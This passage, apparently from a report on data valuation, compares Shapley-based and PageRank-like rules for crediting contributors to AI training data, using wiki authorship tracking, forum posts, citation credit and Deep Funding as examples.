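Its method starts with an evaluator comparing people's positions in a joint project, two people at a time. The odds these comparisons imply must be consistent. If they are 2 to 1 for Ann against Ben and 3 to 1 for Ben against Dana, they must be 6 to 1 for Ann against Dana. An evaluator who passes such tests has exactly one set of weights and priorities, but another evaluator could pass with a different set.

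#### Priority-Aware Shapley

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines weights with any precedence constraints, as long as the lineage has no cycles. The method fills each joining order from last place to first. At each step, the candidates are the unplaced people whose work no other unplaced person depends on, and those with larger weights are more likely to be chosen. A further adjustment ensures that the method gives Faigle and Kern's rule when all weights are equal. A follow-up, *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), also allows cycles.

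A larger weight therefore means joining later, but not necessarily earning more. Someone who joins late gets less credit for material that overlaps with other people's and more for material that complements theirs.

The maximal support axiom does the most to determine who gets paid. It applies when some value requires everyone in a group and the group includes all of its members' sources. Anyone whose work another member built on must then get nothing for that value. For the questions and answers, Ann therefore gets 0 whatever weights the developer chooses, since weights can't override the lineage. The axiom clearly states what precedence implies, but few people would accept it as an obvious principle of fairness in Ann's case.

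Lee and colleagues tested the method on small image collections with eight providers of 100 images each. One supplied originals and another supplied rotated or blurred versions of them. Four supplied images from generative models trained on those two sets. The last two copied from both sets, and one of them also changed the labels at random. On handwritten digits, the ordinary Shapley value gave substantial credit to the copier that left the labels unchanged. A simpler rule, which put the provider of the originals first and everyone else in a second group, also gave it substantial credit, because the copier could still join before the provider of the altered images, one of its two sources. With the full lineage, the copier's value could fall below zero.

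Lee and colleagues also examined what happens when the lineage is wrong, in a different setting where the "contributors" were 12 facts about a person that a model used to predict income. Deleting or adding a single link usually changed the list of values by less than 5%, but a few links had much larger effects. They argue that a good rule should be sensitive to such changes, because if two people both claim a discovery, it should matter whether one followed the other or they worked independently. They suggest testing each link in turn to find the ones most worth verifying.

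### Asymmetric Data Shapley

Zheng and colleagues' Asymmetric Data Shapley applies the same idea to data markets with production records. A market operator sorts contributions into ordered groups. People within each group join in random order, after everyone in the earlier groups has joined. Ann would be in the first group, and Ben and Cat in the second.

Efficiency and linearity are unchanged, and the other two axioms become narrower. A contributor gets nothing if they add nothing in any situation that the declared order allows. Two members of the same group get equal credit if they add the same amounts in all such situations. Zheng and colleagues prove that only their rule meets these four conditions for a given list of groups. It follows that each group's members together receive exactly the rise in the score when their group joins. It also follows that scores for impossible situations,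 such as an audit without data, do not affect credit.

#### Experiments with copies and services

One of their experiments shows how much those impossible situations can matter. In each of 100 simulated markets, two contributors supplied images of handwritten digits, some of which appeared in both sets with conflicting labels. A service removed the duplicates, and another provider then submitted an exact copy of the cleaned data. Computing the ordinary Shapley value requires scores for coalitions that could never occur in this pipeline, so the researchers filled in those scores by four methods. The values are gains in accuracy over guessing.

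| Rule, and treatment of impossible coalitions | Original data | Cleaning service | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, train on whatever is present | 0.235 | 0.002 | 0.144 |
| Shapley, ignore everything after a missing stage | 0.376 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Shapley, restore the missing sources | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Shapley, score the same as guessing | 0.423 | 0.042 | −0.085 |
| Asymmetric Data Shapley, any of the four | 0.366 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

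Ignoring work whose sources are missing resembles the author counterfactual. Restoring the sources resembles the file counterfactual, because a later file then brings the earlier content with it. The copy's credit ranges from 0.144 to a negative number, even though the images, the model and the test are the same. This variation is strong evidence that the ordinary Shapley value depends on hidden assumptions when contributions build on one another. It doesn't show that the bottom row is the fair answer, because a stable rule can still credit the wrong people.

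In other experiments, an organisation that already owned some original data had to choose which altered versions of that data to buy. On three datasets, the new method's rankings generally led to more accurate models than the ordinary Shapley value's did. This makes sense because the organisation cares only about what an altered example adds to the data it already has.

In another test, a buyer chose one of three small datasets in each of 30 rounds to fine-tune a language model. Across four models, the method produced lower errors than leave-one-out or random choice. But the three datasets formed a single group in each round, so the method calculated ordinary Shapley values for the current model. The result supports the use of averages across coalitions but provides little evidence about lineage.

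#### What ordered groups leave out

Groups impose an order on people who have no connection. Suppose Fay, who has never read Ann's or Ben's work, publishes the same 30 points of material that Ben added to Ann's text. She has no sources, so she belongs in the first group with Ann. She gets all 30 points and Ben gets none. A precedence constraint that requires only that Ann come before Ben still favours Fay, but by less. Ben joins before Fay in one of the three permitted orders, so he gets 10 and she gets 20. If independent authors of the same material deserve equal credit, both results are wrong, because Ben gets less only for having also built on Ann's text.

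Zheng and colleagues also use groups to represent stages of training. In their example, two contributors supply identical data. The developer trains on one set first, which raises the score by 5, and on the other at a later stage, which raises it by 1. The ordinary Shapley value could give each contributor 3, while the new method gives them 5 and 1. These numbers describe the training run accurately, but neither contributor copied the other, and the developer decided whose data to use first. A training schedule doesn't provide the moral justification for precedence that authorship does.

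#### When the order is uncertain

Sometimes the records show that one text drew on another but not which came first. If the evidence is enough to estimate how likely each order is, Zheng and colleagues average the payments that result from each order. Otherwise, they calculate a range of payments for each person.

Take the two overlapping bicycle guides, which score 40 for Dana's, 30 for Eli's and 50 for both. If Eli built on Dana's guide, Dana gets 40 and Eli gets 10. If Dana built on Eli's, she gets 20 and he gets 30. The order therefore decides who gets 20 of the 50 points. In general, when two contributions *G* and *H* join a collection *P*, the amount at stake is the size of

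*v*(*P* with *G*) + *v*(*P* with *H*) − *v*(*P*) − *v*(*P* with both)

If the evidence suggests a 50% to 80% probability that Dana came first, her share is between 30 and 36 points, and Eli's is between 14 and 20. A developer could pay Dana 30 and Eli 14 immediately and hold the other 6 until better evidence turned up. When the expression equals zero, the order doesn't affect how much the two contributions earn, so there is no need to investigate it for that purpose.

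In a test with three data-processing services and many duplicated images, records from 400 earlier runs cut the necessary reserve from 3.6% of the total to 1.1%. Those services ran repeatedly under the same scheduling system, so past runs gave evidence of their usual order. Two people write a pair of articles only once, so a developer would have to infer the order from dates, links and the texts themselves. Wikis are a partial exception because they keep a history of every page, but matching the surviving words to their authors takes further work.

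### Contributors within pages and sites

Web data has a membership structure as well as lineage, because contributors write pages and pages belong to sites. In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a value for players who belong to groups. It uses only joining orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. Eyal Winter later extended it to several levels. With sites and pages as the levels, all of a site's contributors arrive consecutively, as do each page's contributors within the site.

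Suppose Dana, Eli, Fay and Gus independently post the same repair tip, worth 60 points to a model. Dana posts on her own page, Eli and Fay share another page on the same site, and Gus posts on a different site. Whoever joins first in a joining order gets the 60 points.

| Grouping | Dana | Eli | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| By page (Owen value) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
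| By site (Owen value) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| By page and site (Winter value) | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 30 |

In the last row, the two sites share the 60 points equally. Gus keeps his site's 30, the other site divides its 30 between its two pages, and Eli and Fay split their page's 15. The tip and the model are the same in every row, so the only reason Gus earns twice as much when sites count as groups is that fewer people on his site posted the tip.

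That may be reasonable if sites negotiate with developers as units, as in the kind of situation the Owen value represents. It is harder to defend if the aim is to reward individual writers, since four people did the same thing and received different amounts. One advantage is that copying within a group can no longer take credit from people outside it. If Ben and Cat post on one site and Ann on another, the file counterfactual gives Ann 30 whether Cat reposts her text once or eight times. If Cat spreads the eight reposts over eight sites, Ann gets 6 again.

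Neither value accounts for who built on whom. If the four successive revisions are all on one page and no other page has the same material, grouping leaves the file counterfactual's shares unchanged, from 1/4 for the first author to 25/12 for the last. A developer who wants to recognise the order of the revisions has to add permission or precedence rules inside the page. Sites can also depend on one another, as when an encyclopedia builds its articles from a news site's reporting. *The Permission-Owen Value* covers that case by combining Owen's groups with permission relations between them. The paper applies this to legal liability, where a court has to divide damages among several groups of people who caused harm through a series of wrongful acts.

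## Working out who wrote what in a wiki

Precedence constraints and permission rules both require a record of who built on whose work. Most web pages have none, but a wiki saves every version of every page, with the date and the account name or internet address of whoever changed it. Wikipedia publishes these histories, and researchers have used them to measure contributions since at least 2007.

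However, a page's history doesn't by itself show who built on whose work. If Dana writes an article's section on trade and Eli later adds one on climate, his version of the page contains her words, but he didn't build on them. A rule that treated the page's versions as a single chain would make Eli's credit depend on Dana's for no good reason. To find out who built on whom, researchers have to follow individual words or sentences from one version to the next.

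### Counting edits and text

The easiest measure is the number of edits each person made. An analysis quoted in Coding Horror's *Mixing Oil and Water*, a blog post on wiki authorship, found that Wikipedia's regulars made most of the edits, but counting letters reversed the result. In its example, only two of the ten people who added the most letters had registered accounts, and one had never edited anything else.

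*TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) followed 13.5 billion words and symbols through the history of every English Wikipedia article up to October 2016. In most months after 2006, registered editors added more than 80% of the text that lasted at least 48 hours, and a small group of them wrote most of it. These later data don't support the idea that outsiders write most of the English Wikipedia.

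*Measuring Contributions to the Wikipedia* (2008) rejects both edit counts and total text as measures of contribution. People can inflate either number, and total text gives no credit to someone who polishes or rearranges an article. The paper mentions dividing revenue as a possible use of contribution measures.

### How long text and edits survive

In *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, Adler and de Alfaro (2007) count a passage as implicitly accepted when a later editor leaves it alone and as rejected when the editor removes it. This approach became known as WikiTrust and uses two measures.

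Text survival is the fraction of the words added in an edit that remain in a later version. The program keeps deleted passages and compares new text with them, so that someone who restores a paragraph isn't credited as its author. A match with deleted text must be at least four words long, because shorter matches are often coincidences.

Edit survival also covers deletions and rearrangements. It measures whether an edit moved the article towards a later version or away from it:

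edit longevity = [*d*(before, later) − *d*(after, later)] / *d*(before, after)

Here "before" and "after" are the versions on either side of the edit, and *d* is roughly the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or move to turn one version into another. The result is 1 if the later version keeps the whole edit and −1 if it undoes the edit completely. Adler and de Alfaro average this result over the next three versions. Because *d* counts deletions as well as insertions, deleting ten wrong words can earn as much as adding ten good ones.

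A replaced word counts as half a word of distance, which protects people whose work others rewrite. Suppose Dana adds a 100-word paragraph and Eli rewrites every word of it. His version is 100 words away from the article before Dana's edit but 50 words away from hers, so her edit scores 0.5. If each replacement counted as a deletion plus an insertion, the distance between their versions would be 200 and her edit would score −1, the same as a spammer's.

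In the full system, authors gain reputation when later editors keep their work. On the French Wikipedia, other editors soon undid 5.7% of all editing by registered users, measured in words, but 23.9% of the editing by those with low reputations. A low reputation is therefore useful for deciding which new edits to check. It would be a poor reason to withhold payment, because more than three-quarters of the editing by low-reputation users wasn't soon undone, and many of those users were new.

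### Tracing each word to its first author

WikiWho, an algorithm developed by Fabian Flöck and Maribel Acosta, identifies the version in which each word first appeared. Flöck (2016), in *Making Social Dynamics and Content Evolution Transparent in Collaboratively Written Text*, describes how it processes each new version of an article:

1. Split the text into paragraphs. If a paragraph is identical to one from any earlier version, even one that somebody has since deleted, its words keep their original authors.
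2. Split the remaining paragraphs into sentences and look for exact matches in the same way.
3. Compare the words that are left with the unmatched words of the previous version. Words that match keep their authors, and the rest belong to the new editor.

The first two steps save time because most edits leave most paragraphs unchanged. They also use context to distinguish copied text from text that matches by coincidence. If two editors begin unrelated statements with "A theory is", each gets credit for their own three words.

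The test compared the algorithm with one by Luca de Alfaro and Michael Shavlovsky, which looks for matching runs of words anywhere in an article's history. Three researchers searched the histories of 40 English Wikipedia articles by hand for the origins of 240 randomly chosen words and symbols. Paid online workers then checked a sample of the answers, along with those on which the algorithms disagreed. The final comparison covered 218 items.

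| Number of versions of the article | WikiWho correct | Rival correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 500 | 95% | 87% |
| 500 to 5,000 | 95% | 76% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% | 64% |
| Over 10,000 | 97% | 77% |
| All | 95% | 77% |

In an earlier, separate test, WikiTrust found the right author only 48.4% of the time. WikiWho's 95% is impressive for articles with thousands of versions, although the researchers replaced or dropped seven items whose origin people couldn't agree on. Flöck acknowledges that leaving out hard cases may have raised the scores slightly. Such cases would also cause the most trouble in a payment scheme, because people would dispute them.

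The exact matching can also give an editor too much credit. If Eli restores a deleted paragraph and corrects one word in the same edit, the corrected sentence no longer matches the old one. The previous version doesn't contain the corrected sentence either, so Eli gets credit for all of it.

### Four editors and 100 words

These measures can differ widely, even for a page with a short edit history. For example, Dana adds 100 words to an empty page, a vandal deletes them, and Eli restores them. Fay then replaces 40 of the words with 40 of her own.

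| Measure | Dana | Vandal | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Words added since the previous version | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Words in the final text, by first author | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Average edit longevity | 0.27 | −0.9 | 0.8 | not yet known |
| Edit longevity × size of edit | 27 | −90 | 80 | not yet known |

Counting edits gives the vandal as much credit as everyone else. Counting added words gives Eli as much credit as Dana, though he may have only clicked once, while tracing each word to its original writer gives him none.

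Edit longevity gives Eli three times as much credit as Dana. Dana's edit scores −1 against the vandal's version, 1 against Eli's and 0.8 against Fay's, for an average of 0.27. Without the vandalism, only Fay's version would have counted and Dana would have scored 0.8, so she loses two-thirds of her credit because the vandal damaged her work and Eli restored it. Adler and de Alfaro's reputation system largely avoids this by weighting each score by log(1 + the later editor's reputation). A vandal with a new account has a reputation of 0.1 and a weight of about 0.1, compared with a weight of 4.6 for an editor whose reputation is 100.

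The split between Dana and Fay depends on whether credit is counted by words or by sentences. *WPTokens* (Joubert, 2026) tracks whole sentences through the history of the French Wikipedia and treats a sentence as the same one as long as roughly half of its characters still match. Suppose Dana wrote ten sentences of ten words each. If Fay changed four words in each, all ten would still count as Dana's, with Fay listed as having updated them. If Fay instead replaced four sentences completely, Dana would be credited with six and Fay with four. Fay changes 40 words in both cases, but she counts as an originator only in the second. Sentence records suit a precedence rule better than word counts do, because they show that Fay worked on Dana's text and not just on the same page.

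### Work that leaves no words

When comparing texts, Joubert leaves out reverted versions and the edits that reverted them. The vandal and Eli therefore disappear from the record of the sentences, although a separate table lists who reverted whom. Such edits are common in Flöck and Acosta's data, where 61.5% of edits to the English Wikipedia removed or restored at least some text and nearly 15% completely undid an earlier edit.

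Whether a utility function reflects this work depends on what its coalitions contain. Suppose a developer copies the page just after Eli restores it, and the 100 words are worth 100 points to a model.

| Rule | Dana | Vandal | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions contain the words each person wrote | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Coalitions contain each person's edits, in the order they happened | 100 | −100 | 100 |
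| Coalitions contain each person's edits, averaged over all joining orders | 83.3 | −16.7 | 33.3 |

In the first row, Eli is a null player. The second row applies a precedence constraint to the whole page. If the developer can't collect 100 points from the vandal, it owes payments worth 200 points for a text worth 100. The third row gives the ordinary Shapley value, with each coalition scored on the page its members would have produced by themselves. Eli then adds value only when Dana and the vandal have both joined before him, which happens in a third of the orders.

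Both lower rows are calculated as if nobody else would have repaired the page. Suppose instead that the developer treats the vandalism as given, and that ten people were watching the page, any of whom would have restored it. The Shapley value then gives Dana 90.9 and each watcher 0.9. Only Eli appears in the history, because he got there first, so the developer can't pay the other nine or even know how many there were.

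Other kinds of maintenance are harder still to register:

- **Deleting errors.** A developer could put a false sentence back, retrain the model and see whether it does worse. Edit longevity rewards the deletion without any retraining, but word tracing ignores it.
- **Finding sources.** A citation may persuade other editors to keep a sentence. If the developer strips out references before training, the model gains from the citation only if the sentence would otherwise have disappeared. *MegaWika 2* (2025) notes that earlier large Wikipedia datasets did not combine article structure with links from individual sentences to their sources.
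- **Settling disputes.** Editors usually do this on discussion pages. According to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022), almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models consist of articles, so a compromise reaches the model only through the wording it produced. To value it, someone would have to guess how the article would read if the argument had continued.
- **Writing templates.** Templates are reusable blocks, such as citation formats, that editors insert with a short code. They make up 35% of the elements in Joubert's data, compared with 19% for sentences. But the credit goes to whoever inserted the code, because the template's own text is on a page outside the dataset.
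- **Running bots.** In 2014, The Signpost (2014), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that automated accounts had made 12% of all edits. The busiest had made over three times as many as the most active human. Many bots maintained links between language editions, which have little obvious value as training text.

Unlike a utility function based on surviving words, one based on edits can in principle reflect deletions and repairs. But one edit's effect on a large model is far too small to detect by retraining. Yin (2025), in *Redefining Value*, suggests adding up each contributor's influence scores, but points out that such scores can't account for the collaboration that made Wikipedia reliable.

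### Surviving text and model performance

Neither WikiTrust nor WikiWho shows that surviving text is more useful to a model. Adler and de Alfaro compared reputation with later deletions and with volunteers' ratings of quality, and Flöck checked only whether WikiWho had found the right author. Survival is probably some evidence of usefulness, since editors tend to remove spam and obvious mistakes, but text also survives because nobody reads it. *SampleMix* (2025) scored a large training collection for quality and rated a substantial part of its Wikipedia text low, often because the articles were very short or incomplete.

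A fair test would be to train one model on long-lasting passages and another on the same amount of short-lived text about the same subjects, after removing vandalism from both. Published experiments instead measure what Wikipedia as a whole adds, with mixed results.

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* reports some of the most direct evidence, although it dates from 2020. Researchers gave Google's T5 model extra training on Wikipedia, then tested it on questions whose answers came from Wikipedia. The extra training had virtually no effect. Training a model from scratch on Wikipedia alone made the answers much worse, however long the training lasted. But scores rose significantly when the researchers hid names and dates in Wikipedia sentences and trained T5 to fill them in. The value of the same editors' work therefore depended on how the developer trained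 the model on it.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) tested a mixture in which a third of the data came from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. The mixture produced better models than web pages alone when the web pages were of lower quality. With the best-filtered web pages, it lowered two overall scores, from 31.1 to 29.9 and from 16.0 to 15.0. The experiment added all five sources at once, so Wikipedia might have helped while something else did harm. Web crawls also contain Wikipedia articles and copies of them, so leaving out the separate Wikipedia file probably still leaves much of its content in the training data.

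Predicting Wikipedia text well is also a poor sign of general ability. *RegMix* (2024) found that a model's prediction error on ordinary web pages best tracked its performance on other tasks, although the researchers had expected error on Wikipedia to track it. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of only 0.045 between Wikipedia error and accuracy across its test tasks. A developer who chose Wikipedia as the validation text for In-Run Data Shapley would therefore reward documents that resemble an encyclopedia, whether or not they made the model more useful.

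Developers still give Wikipedia extra weight. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese language model, lists a weight of 8 for Wikipedia, compared with 4 for a large collection of Japanese web pages and 1 for Chinese and Korean ones. The team picked promising settings by judgement and tried 13 mixtures, so the 8 doesn't measure Wikipedia's value. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), researchers trained a separate model on each source to help set the weights, but assumed that the smaller sources were of high quality.

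### The licence, and copies without a history

Wikipedia's text is under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, which lets anyone reuse it if they credit the authors and release adapted versions on the same terms. Flöck notes that reusers may have to list an article's main authors, but that the wiki software doesn't show who wrote which passage. Instead, reusers often list the people with the most edits, who may have written none of the reused text. Reusers who did this for Dana's page would list the vandal as well as her.

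Wikipedia also accepts a link to the article as credit, since the article's history names everyone who edited it. This is sensible for readers, but it depends on the link. If another site copies the article without the link, and a developer's deduplication keeps that copy instead of the original, the training set contains Dana's and Fay's words without their names or any way to find them.

A developer could recover the names by searching Wikipedia's public histories for the same passage and then running WikiWho on the article. That should work for exact copies, even of old versions, but not for translations or thorough rewrites. Flöck and colleagues also say that no available method tracks text between Wikipedia articles without further work, so if Fay moves Dana's paragraph to a new article, Fay would be credited as its author. Public histories also omit deleted pages, where a passage may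 have begun.

How much this matters depends on what contributors want. Wührl and colleagues argue that a blanket licence, which covers a whole collection for one fee, may meet some financial aims without detailed attribution. Contributors who want recognition do need detailed attribution, because they can build a reputation for expertise only if others can see what they wrote.

### Forums

Finding the author of a text is much easier on a forum than in a wiki. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) observes that a Wikipedia text has many authors, whereas other web texts usually have one. Coding Horror describes how the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow deliberately combines wiki-style editing with a strong sense of authorship and a reputation system.

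Forum text may also be at least as useful to a model as wiki text. *Organize the Web* (2025) tuned a mixture of web pages for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the best mixture increased the share of question-and-answer forums and academic writing. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists both Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, among its high-quality sources for a late stage of training. Like Wikipedia, Stack Exchange uses Creative Commons licences.

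Votes give forums a direct record of what readers thought, but voting is easier to abuse than editing. Adler and de Alfaro point out that on a site where users rate one another, anyone can damage a rival with a bad rating. To do the same damage under their system, a wiki editor would have to undo the rival's work, and would lose reputation if others restored it. A vote also covers a whole post, so it can't show which sentences were useful.

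Replies are weaker evidence of lineage than edits, because they show which post someone was answering but not whether they used anything from it. Fay's changes to the wiki page replaced Dana's wording, but on a forum she would probably post a corrected version underneath, repeating 60 of Dana's words. Both posts could then end up in the training set, and the file counterfactual would split the credit for those 60 words equally between Dana and Fay, although Dana wrote them all.

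## Content that passes through models or is copied in circles

Precedence rules need content to have an order, as in a forum thread, where a correction comes after the post it corrects. This order can fail when sites copy from one another, so that each is partly the other's source. It can also fail when developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote. People's work can then influence a model whose training set contains none of their files.

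Loops often come from incomplete records. Suppose Eli copies a tip from Dana's bicycle guide and Dana later copies one of his. If somebody had saved every version of both pages, each copied tip could be traced to an earlier version and there would be no loop. But a crawler that visits afterwards finds two pages that each contain some of the other's words, and no joining order puts every source before its copy.

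### Passing credit back to sources

One way to handle loops is to pass credit along the links between items instead of ordering the contributors. Each item starts with a direct value, *b*, such as its Shapley value under the file counterfactual. Its owner passes a share *a* of all the credit that reaches the item to the owners of its sources, who pass on the same share of what they receive. The owner of an item with no known sources keeps all the credit that reaches it.

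The total credit that reaches item *j* is then

*r*(*j*) = *b*(*j*) + *a* × the sum, over all items *i* that draw on *j*, of [*w*(*i*, *j*) × *r*(*i*)]

where *w*(*i*, *j*) is the fraction of *i*'s passed-on credit that goes to *j*. In matrix form, this is *r* = *b* + *aW*′*r*, where *W* is the table of these fractions and *W*′ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped.

Suppose Dana's and Eli's pages copy each other and *a* is 1/2. Dana's page has a direct value of 90 and Eli's has 0, perhaps because deduplication kept only hers. Dana's total is 90 plus half of Eli's, and Eli's is half of Dana's, so the totals are 120 and 60. Each keeps half, so Dana gets 60 and Eli gets 30. These amounts add up to the original 90, while the totals add up to 180 because credit is counted again each time it goes round the loop.

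The same rule applies to a chain. If Fay revises Eli's revision of Dana's guide, and only Fay's version has a direct value, again 90, Fay keeps 45 and passes 45 to Eli. Eli keeps 22.5 and passes the rest to Dana, who keeps all of it because she has no source. In a chain of five people, the first would get only 5.6. These amounts depend on people's positions in the chain and not on how much they wrote, so Eli would still keep 22.5 if he had only corrected a comma.

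Passing credit back partly corrects the file counterfactual for Ann, Ben and Cat. In the table, each person's credit starts at their Shapley value, then half of Ben's and Cat's credit passes to Ann.

| Cat's reposts | Ann, Ben, Cat before passing | Ann, Ben, Cat after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 60, 0 | 60, 30, 0 |
| 1 | 20, 50, 20 | 55, 25, 10 |
| 8 | 6, 36, 48 | 48, 18, 24 |

Ann always gets at least 45, however often Cat reposts her text, because she gets half of whatever the others receive. But Cat still earns 24 for eight copies, so the rule limits the damage but doesn't remove the reward for copying.

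### How much credit to pass back

Setting *a* to 1 passes all credit back to its origin. In a chain, the first author gets everything. In Dana and Eli's loop, there is no solution, because Eli's total would have to equal Dana's, and Dana's would have to equal Eli's plus 90. If *a* is just below 1, there is a solution, but the direct values hardly affect it.

| Share passed back, *a* | Dana keeps | Eli keeps |
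|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.85 | 48.6 | 41.4 |
| 0.99 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| 1 | no solution | no solution |

Shapley's axioms don't determine *a*. For any *a* below 1, the amounts people keep add up to the total direct value, as efficiency requires, and doubling the direct values doubles every payment, as linearity requires. The original null player axiom forbids Dana's payment to Eli, because his page has no direct value. A weaker version, covering only people whose work has no direct value and no users, allows every *a*. Symmetry needs a similar change, so that it requires equal payment only for items with the same scores and links.

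PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, uses the same equation, with links in place of copying. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020) proves that it is the only measure that satisfies six axioms about adding, removing and redirecting pages and links. The axioms hold for any value of *a*, so someone still has to choose it, usually around 0.85 or 0.9. Under one of the axioms, merging two pages with identical content and links adds their scores together and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Passing credit back therefore doesn't itself reward extra copies. Cat gains from them in the earlier table because the Shapley values used as direct values already reward copying.

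The choice of *a* can change rankings as well as amounts. Masuyama (2025), in *PureRank*, describes specially constructed networks in which moving *a* between 0.84999 and 0.85001 can put the top pages in any order. Real networks are probably less sensitive to *a*. High values also favour closed groups of pages, which receive credit from outside but pass none back. *A singular perturbation approach for choosing PageRank damping factor* reports that with *a* at 0.85, such groups in two web collections received 1.95 and 3.44 times their fair share, based on their number of pages. A ring of sites that copied from outsiders but linked only to one another would benefit similarly.

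Masuyama's own method has no adjustable parameter. It separates closed groups from the rest of the network, scores each part by a fixed rule and combines the results. Every page's score is positive and uniquely determined, and no one can tune *a* to favour a group. This doesn't make the division fair, though, because the fixed rule is also a choice. Masuyama also notes that scores may be sensitive to link changes that alter the grouping.

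### Credit for citations and software

Researchers have proposed similar rules for academic work, where authors list their sources. *Implementing Transitive Credit with JSON-LD* (2014) suggests attaching a list of credit shares to every paper and software package. In its example, a package's lead developer gets 12.5% of the credit for a paper that used the package. A later paper assigns a tenth of its credit to the first paper, so the developer gets 1.25% of the credit for the later one.

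*From Citations to Contributions* (Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh, 2026) lets the share of credit passed back vary from paper to paper. A language model scores the relative importance of a paper's sections, then its paragraphs, then the passages that discuss earlier work. Credit for those passages goes to the works they cite, and the citing paper keeps the rest. The study considered Shapley values but did not use them, because nobody can observe what a paper would have looked like without some of its references. The scoring method avoids giving the same credit to a central idea and a passing mention, but it measures how prominently a paper discusses a source, not how much the paper depended on it.

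Their method assumes that citations form no loops, which is nearly true of academic papers, and it breaks any loops it finds by deleting links arbitrarily. On the web, the choice of link could decide who gets paid. Deleting the link that makes Eli a source for Dana would let her keep all 90, while deleting the link that makes Dana a source for Eli would give them 45 each. Leaving the loop intact gives Dana 60 and Eli 30.

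#### Deep Funding

The most informative practical test is Deep Funding, an experiment in paying for the open-source code behind Ethereum, a blockchain platform. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta give each project an originality score, which is the share of its funding that it keeps, and pass the rest to the software it depends on. They suggest 0.2 for the Brave browser, which is built on Google's Chromium code, and 0.8 for Solidity, a programming language that depends on little else. In the notation above, *a* would be 0.8 for Brave and 0.2 for Solidity.

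*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a plan to distribute $350,000 among 98 projects and their dependencies. In its example, a project with a tenth of the total weight and an originality score of 80% receives $35,000, keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000 to its dependencies. Traders bet on the scores expert jurors would assign, so the market can cover thousands of links even though jurors check only some of them.

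*Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of how organisers collected the judgements, reports that jurors in a trial disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects mattered more. They also exaggerated differences between projects. The median juror called one project five times as valuable as the other, but the weights that best fitted all the comparisons implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as another tool, which would have given Solidity about a quarter of all the money.

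Jurors agreed more often when projects differed more. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 votes and found that jurors agreed on 63% of pairs of core Ethereum projects and 89% of pairs of lower-level dependencies. The 89% figure comes from only 28 pairs. It also counts only which project jurors preferred, while a payment scheme also needs their judgement of how much more valuable that project was.

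The organisers also found that a complete record of dependencies was of limited use. Software tools list every component that a program installs, but many of these are needed only by other components, and the program never uses them directly. The organisers used a language model to search the code for evidence of use, which cut the number of links from 13,099 to 5,314. *Best practices in software citation* (2026) similarly calls citing every indirect dependency impractical, and recommends putting the full list in a machine-readable file.

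Text has no such file, so a developer would have to infer both the links and the share each one carries. Jurors struggled to judge the shares even when they could inspect the code. Yeung and colleagues' idea of reserving a share for unknown sources would suit web data, because otherwise a page whose sources nobody has found would count as completely original.

### Loops in the joining order

*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* keeps joining orders and makes the rules about them less strict. Each link has a strength, and an order that puts a source after something built on it becomes less likely instead of impossible. When all contributors have equal weights, the probability of an order is proportional to

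exp(−β × the total strength of the links it violates)

where the evaluator chooses β, the size of the penalty. Loops cause no difficulty because every order remains possible.

Dana's and Eli's overlapping guides score 40 and 30 alone and 50 together. Suppose the evidence that Eli used Dana's guide has strength 1 and the evidence that she used his has strength 0.2. With β at 1, Dana joins first in 69% of orders, so she gets 33.8 and Eli gets 16.2. With β at 0, they get their ordinary Shapley values of 30 and 20, and as β grows, the division approaches 40 and 10. If the evidence is equally strong in both directions, they get 30 and 20 for any β.

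This method moves credit only when the order affects what people add. If Dana's page always adds 90 and Eli's always adds nothing, Dana gets 90 however the two pages are linked. Passing credit back would give Eli 30. People can reasonably disagree about whether Eli deserves payment for being a source even when his own page adds nothing to the model.

The method's main test involved loops in people's preferences, not copying. It valued 20 language models by what each added to a combined answer, using votes in which people might prefer one model to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. GPT-4's value rose from 1.26 with no penalty to 6.85 with the largest penalty, then fell to 1.05 when the evaluator also gave open-source models an equally strong priority. The paper concludes that the data alone can't identify the right balance, so evaluators should report results for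 a range of settings. That is good advice for *a* as well, but anyone running a payment scheme eventually has to choose a single setting.

### Training on another model's text

Synthetic data is training material that a model generated. Developers use it to get more examples of things that are rare on the web, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and they often discard outputs that fail a check. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's finished text or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token.

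Suppose a developer trains one model on text by Ann and other people, uses it to write chemistry lessons, and trains a second model on those lessons. Under the file counterfactual, Ann gets no credit because her file was not in the second model's training set. The author counterfactual requires the developer to retrain the first model without her text, generate new lessons, and retrain the second model on them. Her effect would still almost certainly be too small to measure.

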